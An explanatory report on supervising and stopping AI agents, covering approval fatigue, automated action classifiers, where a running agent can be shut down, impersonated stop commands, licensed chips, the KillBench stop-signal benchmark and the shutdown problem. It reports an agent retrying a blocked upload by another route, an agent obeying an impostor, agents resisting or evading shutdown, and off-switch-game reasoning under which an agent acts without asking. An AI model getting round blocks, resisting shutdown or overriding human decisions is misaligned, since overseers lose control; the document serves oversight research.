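In a "watch mode", an agent on a sensitive site, such as a bank's, works only under the user's direct supervision. OpenAI's Operator had such a mode and stopped taking its regular screenshots while the mode was on. But a user can be present without paying attention, just as a driver can keep both hands on the wheel of a self-driving car while thinking about something else.

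An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying another way to reach the same goal. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They recommend that products let users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude changed its approach after an upload to an internal drive failed, and tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. In its automatic mode, Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running with no user to ask, the process ends instead.

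An interrupt button lets users skip approval requests and step in only when something looks wrong. Experienced users seem to prefer this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns (the agent's work between user messages) to around 9%. Anthropic interprets the rise as a sign of active monitoring.

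That is plausible, but most interruptions had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The figures show that experienced users pay some attention, but not whether they would catch a dangerous command in time. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch, but the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

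### How well people check

Approval requests prevent harm only if people refuse the dangerous ones. Research on older kinds of automation gives little reason to expect that they will. People show automation bias, a tendency to defer to an automated system and check less themselves. They miss problems that the system does not flag, and they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

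*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven demanded "meaningful" human input. Green found that the evidence supported none of the three approaches. Adding a token human is enough to get around the first. Under the second, people often override algorithms in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. The third usually relies on explaining the algorithm to its overseers, and explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. Since the review, Article 14 of the EU AI Act has added its own requirement for human oversight.

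Most of this evidence concerns predictions that are hard for anyone to make, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Whether an agent should delete a database looks easier to judge, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, a request to run a file called "setup" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involved both).

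The large number of requests makes this worse. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 20.6% of respondents said they approved requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but that rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are harmless and even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them.

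Anthropic also measured the failure directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This looks like strong evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even the fresh testers missed the command about five times in six. They may have been careless because they were working on somebody else's code in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. Still, better motivation would have to raise the 17% detection rate a great deal to make manual approval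 a reliable safeguard.

### Who takes the blame

A person who approves a harmful action leaves a record of the approval. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how an organisation can use such a person as a "liability sponge", who takes on legal and moral responsibility without having had any real ability to change the outcome. The paper also uses a related term, "moral crumple zone", from M. C. Elish's article *Moral Crumple Zones*. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of its nearest human operator.

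Green describes a case in Detroit where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators. The investigators could have done better, but police leadership had chosen to use the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Crootof and colleagues argue that a human in the loop can fairly be held responsible if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A clerk who has to answer 300 requests a day from the payment agent, each showing only an account number and an amount, has the power to refuse but lacks the information and the time. If a fraudulent payment goes through, whoever designed the clerk's job is mostly at fault.

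### Fewer requests

The usual reply is that approval works if deployers reserve it for actions that are rare, consequential and hard to reverse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two imaginary guards for the same coding agent. One requests human approval five times, while the other requests it hundreds of times and the human has stopped reading by the time the malicious request arrives. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends allowing low-risk actions, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether.

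Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions is at least practical. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls from its business customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would ask for approval about four times. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the calls and judged each one in isolation, and a series of reversible steps can have an irreversible result.

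Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention when a question seems important. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of single permission requests. However, users may reject a plan for reasons other than spotting a danger, such as disliking the approach.

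Yan's experiment is less encouraging. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model flagged for review, and a third set rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

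| Who decided | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

In the second group, the model flagged ten actions for users to approve or refuse, including all seven that went too far. Users should therefore have refused most of the requests they saw, but they approved almost half of those seven. In the third group, people chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed the decision, and then usually approved the actions when asked.

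Halving the number of requests therefore did not make people stricter. But a session of about eleven minutes cannot reproduce the fatigue of a working week, and participants welcomed some of the "overreach". In the group that saw everything, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody seems to have tested the situation that defenders of approval have in mind, where a person gets a handful of serious requests a week, each with a plain explanation of its consequences. *From Delegation to Action Approval* lists the benefit of previewing an action's effects as a hypothesis for future work.

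### Automated reviewers

Asking for approval only in serious cases also requires a way to identify them. Since August, Claude Code has by default replaced most approval requests with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that these cannot lead it to a wrong decision. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the 1,053-tester study. It stopped 800 that humans had approved and missed only six that humans had stopped.

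The classifier did worse on real cases. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions during actual work, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves.

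In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier works better than constant approval requests but wants independent confirmation of the results. Willison imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a download command before testing. The command looks innocent but steals data, and neither a classifier nor a tired human is likely to notice. As a defence, Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do serious harm, which is another application of least privilege.

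Requiring approval can still be useful when the reviewer's judgment adds little, because it delays the action. Crootof and colleagues call this a "friction" role, and suggest that regulators could slow high-frequency trading by requiring a human to approve each trade. The payment company could hold any transfer to a new account for an hour after the manager clicks "yes". That would give a fraud monitor or the real supplier time to object, even if the manager never read the request.

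## Where and how a running agent can be shut down

If limits and approvals fail, someone has to stop the agent. This would be easy for the purchasing agent described earlier, which places a mistaken £500 order every 20 seconds, if it ran entirely on one machine in the company's office. More often, several firms each run part of the agent. Suppose the company, a wholesaler, rents a server from a cloud host to run the agent program, and the program sends requests to a model on the model developer's servers.

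By the time a clerk notices the mistake, the agent has also set other work in motion:

- Twelve orders, worth £6,000, are waiting in the supplier's system. The supplier has accepted them but has not sent the goods.
- A short script on the rented server will order another £4,000 of stock at midnight. It does not use the model.
- A sub-agent on a second rented server is emailing other suppliers for quotes, and can accept them by email.

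### Six places to stop an agent

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent. The table applies them to the wholesaler.

| Place | Who controls it | How soon it acts | What keeps running | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | At the next request to the model | The program, the script and the accepted orders | The wholesaler's other uses of the model |
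| The interfaces to tools | Wholesaler, and the firms that provide the tools | At the next request to the tool | The model and the program, which may try another tool | Anyone who shares the credential |
| The program's server | Wholesaler or cloud host | Within seconds | The sub-agent and the accepted orders | Other programs on that server |
| The model's servers | Developer | Within seconds or minutes | The program, the script and the accepted orders | Every customer of the model |
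| The processors | Their owner, or whoever issues a licence to run them | At once if disconnected, days if a licence has to run out | Copies of the model on other processors | Everyone whose work runs on them |
| The power supply | Data centre or electricity company | At once, unless backup power takes over | Everything in other buildings | Everyone in the building |

A developer can cut off one customer without affecting the rest. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic's safeguards team can throttle, suspend or terminate an organisation's access for violating its usage policy. Suspending the wholesaler would stop both the agent and the sub-agent, since neither can continue without the model, but the midnight script would still run. If the wholesaler's customer-service chatbot uses the same account, it would stop too. A developer that sees only a series of ordinary orders has no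 reason to act until the wholesaler calls. The wholesaler can get the same result sooner by revoking its own key to the model.

The quickest way to stop the spending is probably to revoke the agent's credential for the ordering account. That prevents new orders, including the midnight one, but the sub-agent can still accept quotes by email. Perez warns that a program cut off from one tool may retry, switch to another tool or find another route. An agent may also have used one credential to obtain others. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes linking credentials in a chain, so that revoking one invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. If the agent uses the purchasing manager's login, revoking it locks out the manager as well. Giving each agent its own identity, as a security specialist recommends in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*,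 helps avoid this.

Either the wholesaler or the cloud host can shut down the server that runs the agent program. The agent stops and the script never runs, but the sub-agent continues on its own server. Cloud services can restart a program automatically when it stops, so someone may have to switch off automatic restarts too. The host can act even if it can't reach the wholesaler, though it may not know which of the wholesaler's programs is causing the trouble.

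Shutting down the model's servers affects every customer. Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone to comply with the US government's order of June 2026, because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. No developer would do that over surplus stock, but a shutdown might be justified if many customers' agents were misbehaving in the same dangerous way. Even then, the wholesaler's program would keep running, and it might switch to another developer's model if its engineers had set one up as a backup.

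Disconnecting a single processor in a data centre may not stop an agent, because a large service runs on many processors and can send the next request to another. NVIDIA's Sentry, a hardware design launched in September 2026, is meant to be more precise. It monitors agents from outside the machine they run on. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted boundary. Sentry would probably not react to the purchasing agent, which buys the wrong things but stays within its boundary.

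Cutting the power to the host's data centre would stop the agent program, along with the work of every other customer in the building. The model would keep running in the developer's data centre, and the supplier would still dispatch the twelve orders. Perez adds that a power cut may corrupt the logs that investigators need.

*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly divides the technology behind an AI system into levels. Each level has one or more owners with technical control over it, and each owner can take narrow or broad actions. An infrastructure owner can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. A network owner can temporarily block one internet address or cut the connections between many addresses.

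Perez does not present the list of six places as complete. It leaves out the network and, as Perez points out, the channels agents use to communicate with one another, such as the software store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that anyone considering a stop first ask where the incident is coming from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. The wholesaler can find out whom to contact well before an incident. At three orders a minute, a ten-minute search for the host's emergency number would cost it £15,000.

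### An order of steps

Each of the quick measures leaves something running. If the wholesaler revokes its key to the model, the script still runs at midnight. If it revokes the ordering credential or shuts down the first server, the sub-agent keeps running. Only the supplier can hold back the twelve accepted orders.

Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* how a task can continue despite all the usual signs that it has ended. The program may have acknowledged the cancellation and shut down, and the credential may be invalid, but an outside service may still hold a job that it accepted earlier and will run without checking the credential again.

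One proposal is to first withdraw the task's authority, so that nobody can issue new credentials under it. Each outside service then blocks further actions that depend on that authority and accounts for any work it has already accepted or passed on. In a simulated test, an action scheduled before the stop still went through when the controller only cancelled the task or only withdrew its authority, but not when the receiving service also had a block in place.

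For the wholesaler, a sensible order would be:

1. Revoke the agent's and the sub-agent's credentials for ordering and email, along with any derived from them.
2. Ask the supplier to hold the twelve accepted orders and refuse anything more from the agent's account.
3. Find and disable whatever the agent has scheduled or started, including the midnight script and anything that would start if the agent went silent.
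4. Have a member of staff place the orders that the business really needs.
5. Save the logs, then stop the sub-agent and the agent program, and revoke their key to the model.
6. Check with the supplier and the host that nothing is still running.

The third step matters because stopping an agent can trigger new activity. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Revoking the ordering credential first avoids this because the agent program keeps sending its signal while the engineers look for such tasks. *Safe AI Evaluation* also recommends that a trusted replacement take over any essential service before the agent stops, and that an independent verifier check that the related work has ceased.

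Zhu and Wang allow three answers to that final check: stopped, still running, and unknown. If the supplier does not reply, the answer remains unknown, however long the wholesaler waits.

The order is different for an agent that is breaking into other systems. It could use every minute to spread, so it makes sense to cut its server's network connection immediately, even if that breaks some transactions.

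All this requires firms to cooperate, and they may not. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers formed a voluntary group to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The wholesaler can make cooperation more likely by writing a duty to help with an emergency stop into its contracts.

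### Stop commands that miss something

The agent program's own stop control may not stop everything. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. None guaranteed that a stopped run would take no further action.

Five of the frameworks can pause for human approval before an action. In all five, when an agent took two actions in parallel, pausing one for approval did not pause the other, so a person who then rejected the plan was too late to prevent it. In some frameworks, an action finished after the program had reported that the run had ended or timed out.

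These tests used small programs without a model, to isolate the fault. When Khan ran real models on unmodified frameworks, an action got through in 215 of 1,200 runs (18%). The rate is probably lower in everyday use, because the models made their changes one at a time on a more natural set of retail tasks. But an attacker could cause the dangerous pattern by planting instructions in something the agent reads.

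Khan's remedy is a separate program, outside the framework, that every action must pass through before it takes effect. Once someone cancels a run, this gate blocks the run's remaining actions. It prevented all the failures in Khan's tests and added only about a thousandth of a second to each action. However, it cannot stop an action that bypasses it.

Stopping the faulty agent may also be too late if other agents have already used its output. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a smart-home service. A planning agent produced a faulty schedule, which an assistant used to control a desk lamp. An automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. The alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work.

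Blocking the schedule at that point did not stop the assistant from sending 13 wrong commands to the lamp. Blocking commands to every device protected the lamp but also stopped the healthy automation agent. Zhan and colleagues' own system, Airlock, records what each agent has read. It withdrew only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, so no wrong commands got through and the automation agent kept working. The assistant still used the bad schedule to answer users' questions, which a stricter setting prevents by halting the assistant altogether.

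The wholesaler would face the same problem if a pricing agent had read the purchasing agent's mistaken stock figures. Airlock could trace that connection only if both agents sent all their data through it. Airlock is also designed for faulty agents rather than ones that deliberately try to evade it.

Even automated stop commands take time to arrive. In Zhan and colleagues' main tests, 99% of commands to the busiest site arrived within 2.3 seconds. The first preventable lamp command typically came 7.6 seconds after the alarm, which left time to block it. A share trade that completes in half a second would be over before it could be blocked.

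### Sudden stops, controlled stops and safe states

Engineers of industrial machinery distinguish cutting the power at once from bringing a machine to a controlled halt. The standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies to robots. The last column of the table gives a possible equivalent for agents.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Equivalent for an agent |
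|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | Someone ends the program in the middle of a step |
| 1 | It comes to a controlled halt, then loses power | The program completes or cancels its current step and saves its logs, then loses its credentials and ends |
| 2 | It comes to a controlled halt but keeps its power | The program pauses and keeps its credentials |

Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* says the choice between the two depends on an assessment of the machine's risks. Category 2 is not suitable for emergencies because the power stays on, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*. Pausing a dangerous agent has the same weakness, because the program still has everything it needs to resume. Someone should therefore also revoke its credentials.

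Whether a controlled stop is safer than an immediate one depends on what the agent is doing. Letting the purchasing agent finish recording a payment avoids a mismatch between the bank's records and the wholesaler's, but if the agent is halfway through deleting the customer database, an immediate stop saves whatever remains.

Stopping a chemical plant the wrong way can cause an accident. If a reactor depends on pumped water for cooling and an operator cuts the power to the whole plant, the pump stops but the reaction keeps producing heat. The operator should first stop the flow of ingredients, keep the cooling on until the reaction dies down, and only then turn off the pump. Perez describes how trained operators follow written procedures for such shutdowns. Automatic systems back up the operators by bringing the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Engineers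 commonly design these systems so that a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards that state.

A system must also remain safe after it is stopped. In July 2013 a crew parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down. The air brakes gradually lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

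A safe state for software likewise includes whatever depends on it. For the wholesaler, it means that no outside service will accept further requests from the agent, no transaction is half finished, the logs are intact, and someone else is placing the necessary orders. If the wholesaler supplies hospitals, the last condition may matter most, because a hospital running out of saline is more serious than the expense of surplus gloves. The safest stop might then be to limit the agent to its usual weekly orders until a person takes over.

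A stop should also preserve the agent's records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving every agent one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. Suspending or retiring an agent removes its access without deleting its history. The wholesaler will need that history to find out what the agent did and deal with effects that continue after the stop.

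### Who may give the command

A stop command can itself be an attack. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how an agent called Ash came to shut itself down for an impostor. Ash took instructions over the chat service Discord, where its owner went by Chris. A researcher posing as the owner changed their display name to "Chris" in a channel where Ash already knew them. Ash refused this attempt because it noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed.

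The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there and judged the researcher's identity mainly by display name and tone. It complied with requests to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and settings, and reassign administrative access.

False commands can also come through another agent. In a second experiment, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added a special day with its own instructions to the document, and Ash tried to shut down other agents.

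Giving Ash the owner's permanent user ID would have helped on Discord, but many agents work across several services without a shared ID. An email telling the wholesaler's agent to stop buying from a supplier might come from a rival supplier. *Agents of Chaos* suggests stronger proof of identity, such as cryptographic keys or a second means of identification. Perez argues that the agent should have no part in checking a stop command or carrying it out. For example, an engineer at the wholesaler could log in to the cloud host's control panel with a password and a security key, then shut down the server directly.

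An agent also can't be relied on to stop when it says it will. In another experiment, Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered again whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to block messages or halt its own processing.

The stop mechanism also needs protection from attackers. Perez cites malware, found in 2017 at a Saudi petrochemical plant, that was designed to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. Investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

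Strict identity checks can delay a genuine emergency stop, such as when a child without a password sees an agent overheating an oven. One compromise is to let many people trigger a brief pause, but require proof of identity for anything longer or harder to reverse. Most of the damage to Ash came from the deleted files and the transfer of control. If the impostor had only been able to pause Ash, the attack would have caused just a temporary interruption.

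### Copies that nobody can reach

The wholesaler wants its agent to stop and knows which firms to call. Stopping an agent is much harder when its operator is hostile or unknown, especially if the agent uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model cannot cut off a copy running on someone else's machine. This independence from the developer helped Hugging Face investigate the July attack, but an attacker can also use it to avoid being cut off.

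If investigators find the server, its host can still shut it down. But the operator can start another copy with a different host, perhaps in another country, or on privately owned computers. A capable agent might also copy itself to avoid shutdown. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may take a combination of broader measures and more coordination. Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch was "near impossible to implement today", and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He advised companies to control their own agents and keep other people's out.

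#### Processors that need a licence

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that stop by default and run only while someone keeps renewing their licence. This would make it possible to stop a model without finding it. The paper points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown location, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet.

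Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control an essential part of the chip's work, such as routing data. A block has a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip is turned on and falls by one with every operation. It gets more in four steps:

1. The block generates a new random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
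2. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry.
4. If the signature is genuine, the block increases its allowance.

An old licence cannot be reused, because the block generates a different number each time. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. To get around the system, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip like NVIDIA's H100.

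The most obvious drawback is that the chips do not exist yet. New chips take years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace those already in use. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), Petrie proposed a version that works through firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Some existing chips might be able to support it within a year, but it would be more vulnerable to physical attacks.

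Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not stop legitimate users, but refusing to renew a licence would then take days to have any effect. An agent placing three orders a minute could place another 8,640 if its model's licence had two days left. The licence's expiry would also stop everything else on the chip. Petrie suggests that later versions could authorise particular models or tasks.

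The authoriser's keys are another weakness. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to approve each use.

Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, objected to earlier proposals of this kind, saying they would raise costs for American chipmakers and make users fear a unilateral shutdown by the US government. That fear is reasonable if a single government holds the keys. Sharing the keys between countries would reduce the fear but make it harder to agree on a shutdown.

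#### Stopping an agent through what it reads

A website that a hostile agent visits controls its own pages but none of the six places. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park) introduces KillBench, a benchmark that tests whether text on a page can make an agent stop.

Lee and colleagues gave agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal data or looking for security flaws in a website, and disguised the requests in ways known to get past models' safeguards. The second page each agent visited contained a stop signal. They counted how often the agent halted as soon as it saw the signal, leaving out runs in which it had already refused the task. They compared four kinds of signal: a direct command planted in the page, a legal warning, a string of characters that a computer had optimised to cause refusals, and a text that their own system, AutoGuard, had selected because it worked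 against several models.

They also ran 250 harmless tasks to see whether the signals would stop legitimate agents. Without a signal, an agent using GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of the tasks.

| Signal | Harmful runs halted, on average | Halted when the model had no safeguards | Harmless tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard's text | 47.1% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| Planted command | 46.3% | 36.4% | 0.8% |
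| Legal warning | 22.6% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Optimised characters | 3.7% | 0% | 48.4% |

The share of runs halted varied widely between models. AutoGuard's text halted 98% of runs by an agent that used Grok 4.3 and could see images. Across all the signals, the average was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma 4, an open-weight model.

The third column comes from an open-weight model that someone had altered to remove its safeguards, so it is the closest to a hostile copy. Surprisingly, two of the signals still halted this model more than a third of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that the alteration affected how the model responds to its user but not to the content of web pages.

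A hostile operator could easily make an agent more resistant to stop signals, though. When Lee and colleagues instructed agents in advance to ignore such signals, AutoGuard's success rate fell to 16.4% and the planted command's to 7.7%. An operator could also remove the signal from the page before the model read it. KillBench did not test this, because it showed every agent the signal. Developers also try to make models ignore instructions planted in web pages, since criminals use such instructions to hijack agents. A model that has learned to ignore them may well ignore a stop signal too.

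The two most effective signals also prevented most legitimate work, which is just as serious a problem. A shop that put them on every page would turn away many of its customers' agents. Lee and colleagues suggest using them only on sensitive pages, such as payment or bulk download pages. Even there, a site can often use more dependable controls. If the wholesaler's supplier grows suspicious of the orders, it can suspend the account, which works whether or not the model responds to the signals.

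## Whether an agent will let itself be shut down

A supplier can suspend an account, and a cloud host can shut down a server, whatever the agent does. Telling the agent to stop would often be simpler, but it works only if the agent complies. A cooperative purchasing agent could finish recording a payment, cancel its midnight script and list its sub-agents before shutting down, which would save the wholesaler much of the searching.

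The disposition to comply is part of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues gave the term its technical meaning in 2015, with four conditions that Thorstad (2026) restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible agent:

- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
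- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes

An agent could meet the first condition and fail the second, for example by stopping whenever its operator asked but persuading the operator never to ask.

### Why an agent might keep running

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, quoted in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026), gives the standard reason to doubt that this would work. A machine told to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to stay on, if necessary by disabling the switch. The machine needs no survival instinct for this, and the same reasoning applies if its goal is to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi. Philosophers call a subgoal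 that helps with many different goals "instrumentally convergent".

Some researchers have tried to express this intuition mathematically. Turner and colleagues (2021) argued that, in certain simplified environments, the best strategy for most possible goals avoids shutdown because shutdown closes off every other option. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) considered trained agents, assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have produced the right behaviour in training. They constructed new situations in which staying on is the better choice for most of those goals.

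That assumption is hard to believe. Thorstad compares it to supposing that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino one because they had never seen an albino snake. Models, like people, apply much of what they learn to similar cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also objects to Turner and colleagues that knowing what most possible goals would favour is little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave. Thorstad adds that an agent can have several goals at once, and one may be to respect people's wishes.

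These are good objections to the claim that almost any agent will resist shutdown. They are weaker against the narrower worry that a model may well learn to give finishing tasks too much weight if its developer rewards it thousands of times for finishing them and seldom for abandoning one on request.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looked for conditions that would give an agent a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the game, the agent is considering a single action worth *u* to a human, where *u* may be positive or negative. The agent is trying to benefit the human but does not know *u*. It can act without permission, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off.

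A human who knows *u* allows the action when *u* is positive and switches the agent off when it is negative. Deferring to this human is therefore worth either *u* or 0, whichever is larger, and the agent can expect to gain the average of that, E[max(*u*, 0)]. If the agent decides alone, it has to choose between acting, worth E[*u*] on average, and switching off. The best it can do is max(E[*u*], 0). Deferring is never worse:

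$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[u],0)$$

This holds because max(*u*, 0) is never less than *u* or 0, so its average can't be less than E[*u*] or 0. Deferring is strictly better if the agent thinks *u* could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent is considering a large order that has a 60% chance of gaining £10,000 and a 40% chance of losing £20,000. In thousands of pounds, its options are worth:

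- **acting:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- **switching itself off:** 0
- **deferring:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Now suppose the manager makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the order is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. It is better than switching off only if *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%.

Real reviewers may not make both kinds of mistake equally often, so that margin may be less generous than it seems. The professional testers in Anthropic's approval study let through 86% of the dangerous commands. If the manager approved every good order and 86% of the bad ones, deferring would be worth about −0.9, and the agent would do better to switch itself off.

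A confident agent is more worrying because it has less reason to defer. If it is 95% sure that the order is good, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. If the manager is wrong more than 9.5% of the time, the agent's best choice is to place the order without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to let the toddler switch the car off, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. If an agent is certain about *u*, any chance of human error removes the reason to defer.

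The result holds only under several assumptions. The agent must be pursuing the human's interests rather than its own, and it must be uncertain what those interests are. The human must understand the proposed action well enough to judge it. Waiting must not reduce the action's value, and the agent must do what it proposed once it has permission. The human's decision must also depend on *u*. If the off switch operated at random, the agent would learn nothing from its use, and deferring would never be the best choice.

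Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) objects that this analysis treats an irrational human as one who picks the worst option, which few people do. The 2025 paper proves that if the human's rationality is merely limited, an agent will stay under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the human wants.

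Today's language models do not clearly meet that condition. Developers often train them with a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. As Benavoli and colleagues point out, standard neural networks give a single best estimate, without the uncertainty that the argument requires. The off-switch game is therefore more useful as a target for designers than as a prediction about existing agents.

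### Learning from interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without understanding the off switch. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) deals with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns which of them bring rewards. The paper's example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. If the robot is outside when it rains, a person stops it and carries it in.

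To put numbers on this, suppose that sorting earns 6 points, fetching a box earns 10, and it rains on half of the robot's trips. What it learns depends on how it calculates the value of going outside:

- Sarsa, a common learning algorithm, uses the action that actually came next. Half the trips earn 10 and half earn nothing, so the robot values going outside at 5 and learns to stay in and sort.
- Q-learning, another common algorithm, uses the best action available at the next step, whatever happened in practice. The robot still values going outside at 10 and keeps going out.

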